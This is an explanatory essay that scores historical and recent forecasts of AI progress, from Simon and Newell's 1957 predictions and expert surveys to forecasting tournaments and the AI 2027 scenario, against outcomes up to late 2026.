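years left = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ present level)

In the 1990s some American defense thinkers argued that vehicles and rockets were starting to improve about as fast as computers. Computers' pace, a doubling every two years, means a thousandfold improvement in twenty years. O'Hanlon notes that most internal combustion engines turn 20 to 30% of their fuel's energy into motion, about half the theoretical maximum. At that pace, engines would reach the maximum in two years, so the claim could not be right about engine efficiency. But if efficiency rises by 1% a year, engines would take about 70 years to reach the limit, so it makes no difference to a twenty-year forecast.

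The cost of reaching orbit is an extreme example of a cost far above its physical limit. Putting a kilogram into low orbit takes about nine kilowatt-hours of energy, roughly a dollar's worth of electricity, but launch companies have charged thousands of dollars. The price could fall a thousandfold or not at all without violating physics, so a forecaster has to look at reusable rockets and the number of customers.

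The limit also has to apply to every way of doing the job, not just one. Kott compared weapons from the longbow to the modern tank by how much energy they could direct at a target per second, per kilogram of weapon. Individual designs reached a plateau, but new ones took over, and the overall figure doubled about every 60 years before the 1830s and about every 15 years since. Kott chose the measure and the break in the 1830s with hindsight, and a successor doesn't always come, as the history of airliner speeds shows. Still, a forecast that a shortage of electricity or chips will slow AI computing depends partly on whether engineers can find a way around the shortage.

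Seawater absorbs light, which limits every optical sensor regardless of its design. Some of the same defense thinkers expected new sensors to make the oceans transparent, and O'Hanlon replied that almost no light gets beyond 100 to 200 meters. If water absorbs half of a laser beam every 25 meters, which is roughly right for clear ocean, a laser a thousand times as powerful would reach only 250 meters further, or 125 meters deeper if the light has to come back. That thousandfold gain is about twenty years of progress at the pace of computing, and it would hardly matter in an ocean that is nearly four kilometers deep on average.

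## How earlier forecasts of machine intelligence turned out

Artificial intelligence has been hard to forecast, even though it runs on computers and old forecasts about computers have done better than most. In the 1950s and 1960s, well-informed people expected machines to equal human experts within ten to thirty years, but much of what they described came decades late. More recently, AI researchers expected machines to improve at mathematics more slowly than they did.

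### Simon and Newell's four predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He had written the lecture with Allen Newell, and the two had recently helped build a program that found proofs in logic. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints their four predictions for the next ten years.

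| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, 2026 on a strict one |
| A computer will write music that critics find of considerable aesthetic value | Roughly the 1990s |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Has not happened |

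All four had failed by 1967. The chess prediction came true thirty years late, a delay three times as long as its horizon.

It is harder to say when the prediction about a theorem came true. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colors are enough for any map, but they designed the proof and the computer only checked cases. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The result was new, but few mathematicians would call it important. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a clearly important result, with the company's model Claude.

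Critics disagree about whether the music prediction came true. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for real Bach. Psychologists use computer models, but they still state most of their theories in ordinary words.

In Rapaport and Simon (1998), an exchange of emails, Simon called his predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. A Japanese panel, which ignores dates, might by then have counted two or three of the four as correct, but none would have counted under Mullins's 30% window.

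Simon and Newell had based their dates on a handful of early successes. One program could tell the letter O from the letter A, another played decent checkers, and a computer at the University of Illinois composed music. They admitted that such examples were "still very few". Unlike computer memory or transistors, AI had no measured rate of progress that they could extend.

From 1967, chess programs played in tournaments against people and earned ratings that measured their progress. These ratings rose fairly steadily. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the trend and correctly predicted that a computer would beat the best human players before 2000.

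### What the RAND panel expected of machines

The automation panel in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 survey allowed more time than Simon and Newell. Some of its dates were good.

| Item | Panel's median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links from shops to banks to check credit | 1974–79 | Electronic card authorization began in the early 1970s |
| Automated searches for legal information | 1974–79 | The Lexis service opened in 1973 |
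| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–79 | Around 2016, for widely used languages |
| Widespread robots for refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection | 1979–90 | Only partly, with robot vacuum cleaners from 2002 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 2023 at the earliest |

The panel expected credit checks, legal searches and translation at about the same time. Credit checks and legal searches needed storage and communication, which were improving steadily, and both services arrived on time or slightly early. Translation also needed a way to handle meaning, and good translation came about forty years late. The US Air Force used a translation program from 1970, but its users had to tolerate poor grammar.

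The IQ item also shows how a Delphi survey can go wrong. The panel disagreed widely at first, so Gordon and Helmer reworded the question to explain that the machine only had to answer printed questions in English, possibly with diagrams. Between the third and fourth rounds, the median answer moved from 1995 to 1990, and the middle half of the answers narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000.

In 2023 the psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT the verbal parts of a standard IQ test and estimated its verbal IQ at 155, though it could not yet take the parts with pictures. That date falls inside the panel's earlier range but 23 years outside its final one, so the panel had become less accurate as it grew more confident.

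These forecasts are not a fair basis for judging the whole field. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 but finds that people commonly exaggerate how extreme the best-known predictions were. After about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier optimism had failed. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks.

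### Waiting for enough computing power

Some forecasters based their predictions of human-level AI on the price of computing, which follows a steady trend. They estimated how much computing the brain does and worked out when a machine of that power would become affordable. They expected human-level AI at about that time, or some years later.

In 1950, Alan Turing guessed from estimates of the brain's storage capacity that a machine would need about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, to imitate a person in conversation. He predicted that by about 2000, a questioner would fail to identify the machine at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Ordinary personal computers had roughly 125 megabytes of memory by 2000, but no program could imitate a person that well.

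In 2014 a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy fooled a third of its judges. Ten years later Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute conversations. Under Mullins's rule, a fifty-year forecast can be off by 15 years, so Turing's forecast counts as correct only if the 2014 result is accepted.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the most explicit calculation in 1998. He started with the retina, the part of the eye that does the first processing of an image. It handles about a million points ten times a second, and he thought that a computer would need about 100 instructions to do the same work for each point. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so:

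10⁶ points × 10 per second × 100 instructions × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁴ computer instructions a second, and he expected cheap machines to reach this level in the 2020s. In early 2025, a graphics card that cost about $2,000 could perform about that many arithmetic operations a second at its peak, so his hardware forecast was accurate. But the card could not do what a person can, and the best AI models of the time ran on far larger machines.

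Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times Moravec's. Computers would take about 15 years longer to reach the higher figure if their power doubled every two years. Kurzweil also allowed roughly a decade after the hardware arrived to develop the software, and he has long predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. He has a public bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The bet's rules are much stricter than Turing's and give each judge two hours with each candidate.

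Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, was also impressed by the growth of computing power and data. Around 2010 he published a probability distribution for when human-level AI would arrive, which peaked in 2025 and had a mean of 2028.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated the computing needed to train an AI, rather than to run one, in the "biological anchors" report. If a person's brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it has performed about 10²⁴ by the age of 32, or about a billion seconds. That was one of the lowest of Cotra's six anchors. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was an estimate of all the computing done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them with forecasts of chip prices, spending and better algorithms. Luu criticized the report for relying on future chip prices.

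Cotra estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by around 2050, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022 she moved that date to 2040, partly because AI that could automate AI research now seemed enough to start that change, and training it might take less computing power.

The forecast depends heavily on the choice of anchor. Developers passed 10²⁴ operations in a single training run around 2021, and the predicted transformation did not follow. If the largest training runs used ten times as much computing every two years, they would take 34 years to grow from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ operations.

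### The step from computing to intelligence

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, describe many of these forecasts as "Moore's law hence AI". They distinguish grind, steady work that people can schedule fairly well, from insight, which nobody can schedule. Faster chips come from grind, so a forecaster who predicts human-level AI from faster chips has to show that no new insight is needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left out this step.

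They used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight. They wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem, though its age suggested that a solution wasn't close. A solution came 14 years later, which supports their view that insight is hard to forecast, but not their inference from the problem's age.

The history of AI since 2012 offers some support to both sides. Researchers needed new methods, such as the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which today's language models are built on. But those methods worked well largely because people could train them with enormous amounts of computing power. Plentiful computing power also lets researchers try more ideas, so it probably brings some insights sooner, which is close to Albright's account of cheap experiments.

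Of the dates Legg, Kurzweil and Cotra gave for human-level or transformative AI, only the 2025 peak of Legg's distribution has passed as of December 2026. AI has overtaken most experts at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but no system can do everything a person can, including physical work. Still, Legg's date of 2028 and Kurzweil's of 2029 look far more reasonable now than when they were chosen.

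Forecasts based on computing power have already done better than Simon and Newell's at ruling out early dates. Moravec's calculation implied that cheap human-level machines would not exist before the 2020s, and they didn't. Such calculations seem less useful for predicting when those machines will arrive.

### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts against 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI.

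Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, and found that it did not hold. Of the 55 predictions by people whose lifespans they could estimate, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Past predictions partly fit the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. About a third of the supposed experts' predictions (21 of 62) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were no different from anyone else's. They also found much the same pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed.

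The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. An 80-year forecast made in 1960 could not yet have failed, so the failed group was bound to contain mostly predictions with short horizons.

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 finding about experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. It had a column for how the forecaster had reached the prediction, and one possible entry was "expert authority". Kurzweil, Moravec and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong regrouped the data.

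| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Every group except the "others" still favors forecasts of 10 to 25 years, but the groups clearly differ. People who believe human-level AI is near may be more likely to work on it, so the optimism of general-AI researchers doesn't necessarily reflect better knowledge.

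Katja Grace's research group, AI Impacts (2015), also edited the collection and interpreted the statements differently. Armstrong had used the midpoint of any range, so "within 100 years" became 50 years. AI Impacts instead recorded the year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. That moved the median from 2030 to 2037. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among researchers in general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers.

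AI Impacts found that people surveyed about human-level AI gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people did in public statements. People with a surprising view have more reason to publish it, so the famous predictions can give a misleading impression of what the field expected. In 1972, near the end of the first wave of hype, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about human-level AI, and most thought it was at least 50 years away.

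### Three surveys of AI researchers

Grace and several colleagues have run the largest surveys of this kind. They invited researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences to estimate when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to judge feasibility and ignore adoption. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third.

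| Year of survey | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The predicted date for machines to be able to do every task barely changed in the six years between the first and second surveys, then moved 13 years closer in the year between the second and third. ChatGPT came out during that year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019 that also produced a date of 2060, so the earlier answers were at least consistent.

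The last column is odd. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too. Yet researchers expected machines to reach that point for occupations about 70 to 100 years later than for tasks. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. The people asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and some may have considered when machines would be adopted, not just when they could do the work, despite the instructions.

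Wording also mattered in another way. Half the respondents named the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task, and the rest gave the chance for certain fixed years. In 2023 the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's 34 years. Even 34 years is less than the combined answer of 37 years given in 2022, so researchers really had changed their minds.

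These inconsistencies suggest that many researchers had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. The dates, like the RAND panel's medians, look much more precise than the opinions they were based on.

### Which milestones came early

The 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones, many of which can now be scored. The table gives the date by which the researchers as a group saw a 50% chance of success.

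| Milestone | 2016 forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds, a video game | 2019 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by 2023 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room as well as a person | 2024 | 2022 |
| Write simple programs in Python from a description and examples | 2024 | 2021 |
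| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | 2022–23 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 |

Levermore (2023) scored all 32 milestones in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached ten, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' probabilities. AI had reached four of the eight milestones that they had given at least an even chance by then, and six of the other 24. The forecasts were well calibrated, though over only six and a half years. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better), and it would have been 0.27 if the researchers had expected every milestone to take 50% longer.

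A forecaster who gave every milestone the same 31% chance would also have scored 0.21. Nobody in 2016 could have known that 31% was the right figure, but the comparison suggests that the researchers were better at judging the overall pace than at telling which milestones would come first. Levermore rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which probably made their score worse.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar verdict on the 2016 survey, finding that it dated six milestones too early and six too late. He was especially struck that the researchers had correctly dated the history essay to 2023, but that date comes from only one of the survey's two ways of asking the question. The combined forecast was 2026, about three years too late.

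A new panel's answers to the same questions in 2022 were badly wrong. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023, and the panel had predicted all of them too late. It expected AI to master poker in 2027, eight years after a program had beaten top professionals. Respondents may have thought that questions about feats AI had already achieved were a trick, but that can't explain their error on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. They had expected those to take between four and ten years.

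Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds right for an easy or a hard problem and give the same number whenever they are asked. If so, the typical predicted date should have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, but it moved three. The 2016 panel may therefore have been partly lucky, because its usual answer for problems of medium difficulty happened to be about right when counted from 2016.

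Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in robotics and games. The slow progress in robotics fits Kott and Perconti's division between informational and physical technologies. Robots could fold laundry in demonstrations in 2024 and 2025, but more slowly than a shop worker. The slow progress in games doesn't fit that division. However, the survey asked only whether a leading laboratory could succeed within a year if it tried, so AI may have been capable of winning at Angry Birds for some time without any laboratory being interested enough to demonstrate it.

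### Decades early in mathematics

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2016 the typical researcher gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2031. In November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 competition, in which the best human had scored 90. The 2022 panel's forecast of 2027 was much closer.

Respondents to the 2016 survey put the 50% date at about 2060 for AI that could routinely and autonomously devise and prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals of the time. In 2023, Grace and colleagues still found a forecast wait of 22 years for this, and one of 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list. That list includes the Riemann hypothesis, so the second forecast was about 24 years too late. The first is only partly fulfilled, because AI now proves theorems of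 that standard but people still choose many of the problems and guide some of the work.

As of 2026, a forecast for 2050 can be proved wrong only if AI has already reached the milestone, so these cases don't show that researchers generally set their distant dates too late. But the 2016 survey had only three milestones more than thirty years away. Within a decade, AI has reached one and gone most of the way to another. That leaves only a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, which the researchers expected around 2049.

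## How AI forecasts made since 2021 have scored

No AI forecast made since 2021 has reached a ten-year horizon yet. Those that can already be scored looked one to five years ahead, so they test long-range skill only indirectly. They are otherwise better evidence than most older forecasts, because many of them answer precise questions with probabilities, much as Muehlhauser wanted in 2019. Most of the people who made them underestimated how fast AI would improve.

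### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI also did better than most of the forecasters expected on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems.

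| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than four separate ones.

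Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, but the experts did better on AI and worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their better score on AI may only reflect people's tendency to expect a lot from the technology they work on.

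The errors also fit the gap between informational and physical technologies found by Albright and by Kott and Perconti. One informational technology beat the forecasts and two physical ones fell short, though three technologies are too few to prove much.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as the bottom 3% of participants. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple baselines, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The medians of everyone's forecasts were much more accurate and may have slightly beaten "nothing changes", but they did not beat "the trend continues". Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which suited these baselines.

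The organizers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the risks humanity faces by 2100. So far, then, a good three-year record gives little help in deciding whose long-range forecasts to trust, which is what the organizers had hoped to learn.

Forecasters had already made the same mistake about benchmarks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes two contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, organized in 2021 and 2022. In the first, professional forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to reach about 13% by mid-2022, but it reached 50%. Their forecasts were too low again in the second contest, even though they knew the first result. Here the AI experts did even worse than the forecasters, the reverse of the tournament's result, so it is unclear which group understands AI progress better.

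### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven famous problems. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. That summer a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the other six. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, whose 339 members include leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry.

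The median expert put the chance at 60% by 2040, with a quarter of the panel above 81% and another quarter below 30%. For 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives medians of 20.4% for the experts and 20.5% for a group of superforecasters.

The first solution took about a year. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the agents found a case in which the equations for fluid flow "blow up". OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

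Ten weeks later, on November 20, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

If the panel's 20% chance by 2030 is spread evenly over the period, the chance of this happening before September 2026 was only about 4 or 5%. One event that unlikely would not discredit a forecaster, but the same panel's forecasts for mathematics benchmarks were also far too low.

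The panel's forecast is partly defensible because the question depends on a credible report from the Clay Institute, whose rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on the study, gave only 2% for 2027 for this reason, but he gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be "no", even though AI has already done the mathematics. The answer for 2030 may also be "no" if the institute takes as long as it did over the Poincaré conjecture, when seven years passed between publication and the announcement.

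If the experts had all allowed two years for the institute's approval, their 20% would have covered proofs up to the end of 2028, and the implied chance of a proof by September 2026 would rise only to about 7%. The rule can't explain much of the caution about 2040 either, because it leaves thirteen years to find a proof. The quarter of the panel who gave less than 30% must mostly have doubted that AI could do it.

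Other forecasts were further off. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind. Todd, who writes about AI timelines and had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

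Metaculus forecasts continued to give late dates even as AI progress in mathematics sped up. In June 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. That question is stricter because the AI must work alone and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Only 17 people had answered it. On a question written by the user isinlor (2020), forecasters in November 2025 gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem to be solved, whenever that happened.

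*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as late as July 2026 and was 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz notes that many people on the site rarely update their answers, so forecasters probably expected a somewhat earlier date, though nowhere near 2026. In about a week after the proof, bettors using real money raised their odds of someone resolving P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz considers the new figure an overreaction and the old one too low.

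Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made one of the best forecasts at the beginning of 2025, when he said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A different company solved one about two months later than he had suggested. Mayland says this remark influenced his own forecast more than anything else, though he had to decide whether it was hype. He also considered that the problems were about a century old on average and that only one had been solved. In doing so he assumed, as Armstrong and Sotala did in their argument about the Riemann hypothesis, that the rate of discovery would stay similar to what it was when people did all the work.

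### One year ahead

The website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the results with the survey's organizers. The starting scores below include those of o3, an OpenAI model that appeared around the time the survey opened.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
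| RE-Bench: machine learning problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
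| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact, although the RE-Bench outcome covers only five of its seven problems. The SWE-bench Verified forecast missed by about 7 percentage points, the OSWorld forecast by about 13, and the Cybench forecast by 20. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was only slightly better than assuming no change, but the other four were much better. Some people who forecast too low a score on Cybench had not extended its trend at all. Others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests might attract unwelcome scrutiny.

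The respondents did less well on questions about dangerous capabilities. They estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk ratings, and three of these questions had a clear outcome. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median respondent had given this a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. The three median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

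The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of 2024, the companies' combined revenue was already about $6.4 billion. If the respondents had applied the same growth to that figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion. That would still have been well short, because revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year.

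These respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI researchers. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet they underestimated revenue too. Those who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so the survey doesn't support either group's longer-range views.

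### Scenarios from 2021 and 2024

Some of the best-known AI forecasts are scenarios, which tell a connected story about several years. It makes more sense to score a scenario's steps separately, because scoring the whole story as right or wrong would be too harsh. A scenario with ten independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 35% chance of coming true in full.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The table shows how some of their main predictions scored as of December 2026.

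| Author | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | In 2022, chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic | Right: ChatGPT came out that November |
| Kokotajlo | The largest training run by 2024 takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Very close, by outside estimates |
| Kokotajlo | In 2025, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | Early: a Meta program ranked among the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 |
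| Kokotajlo | By 2026, rival systems of propaganda and censorship divide the internet into four territories | Has not happened in that form |
| Aschenbrenner | By 2025 or 2026, models outpace many college graduates | Right for much written and computer work |
| Aschenbrenner | Around mid-2026, one large company earns $100 billion a year from AI | Wrong, though OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate by July |
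| Aschenbrenner | Openly available models fall well behind | Wrong so far: the best are some months behind |
| Aschenbrenner | By 2027, models can do the work of an AI researcher | Not yet due |
| Aschenbrenner | By 2027 or 2028, the US government runs its own project to build human-level AI | Not yet due |

Kokotajlo's technical predictions were impressive for 2021, when few people outside the field had used a language model. His political predictions were much weaker. He expected AI propaganda to transform public life, and much of the essay is about its effects. Many other people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, and nobody chose Kokotajlo's essay in advance as the one to score. It became well known largely because its technical predictions came true.

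*Situational Awareness* is a fairer test in this respect because it was widely read as soon as it came out. Aschenbrenner mainly extended trends. He expected the computing power in the largest training runs to grow about threefold a year and better algorithms to add another factor of three, for combined growth of roughly tenfold a year. Both trends have more or less held, and investment has grown even faster than he projected.

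His mistake about open models also weakens his broader argument that the United States could keep a lasting lead if its companies closely guarded their algorithms and trained models. If rivals can download a nearly equal model a few months later, secrecy protects that lead for much less time. The very best models are still closed, but a lasting lead would require a larger gap between them and open models.

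### The pace of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and four others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI companies automate first their programming and then the rest of their research, and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have since checked the scenario several times. They describe their results as a pace, which is roughly

pace = time the scenario took to reach a given level ÷ time it took in reality

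For example, OpenAI was worth about $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion two months later, by June 2025. OpenAI took six months to reach that value, in October, so by this measure progress was about a third as fast as in the scenario. This measure is crude because a private company's valuation changes only when investors buy shares.

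The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) put the overall pace of progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's. The group stretched the rest of the scenario to match. The scenario's final year, 2027, begins about 21 months after the scenario was published and ends about 33 months after. Dividing these figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the final year to the period from late 2027 to mid-2029. The calculation assumes a constant pace, and the group expected slower growth in computing power to cause further delay.

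The overall figure varies by up to 26 percentage points depending on how the results are combined. The group had 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. Averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories gave 58 to 66%, while counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group reasonably preferred the first method because it didn't want computing power to dominate.

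An error in the original scenario created a similar problem. One of its graphs showed the growth of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The curve did not match the group's own model. Real progress was at 66% of the pace on the graph but 104% of the pace in the model, so the same measurements can count as well behind schedule or slightly ahead.

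In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90%. AI progress may have sped up, but the update also dropped predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power because they were old. One of these, a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, was among the scenario's clearest misses, as the best actual score was 74.5%. The new range also overlaps with the 75 to 84% that the group could have reported in February. The two headline figures don't show how much of the increase came from faster AI progress and how much from the change in scoring.

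The scenario's descriptions of events were mostly right for 2025. AI agents appeared, impressed people in demonstrations and were often unreliable. Some of these descriptions were easy to get right, and the group admits that one passage about how companies train models was already true when it published the scenario. The main errors concern competition. The scenario put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the group thinks the real lead was two months at most. It also predicted that the Chinese government would bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, and Lifland and colleagues see no sign of this.

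The most recent check, by contrast, suggests that progress has been faster than forecast. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that in November AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, a level the scenario had placed five months later. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance. In response, they moved up their forecasts for automated AI research to 2027.

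This result deserves some caution because it depends on a rough estimate. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from a factor of 1.3 to a factor of 3. If the true factor is 1.3, AI accounts for a factor of only about 1.2. In February the same group had put AI's effect on software research well behind the scenario, partly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Because nobody can measure this effect directly, the same forecast can look late in February and early in November.

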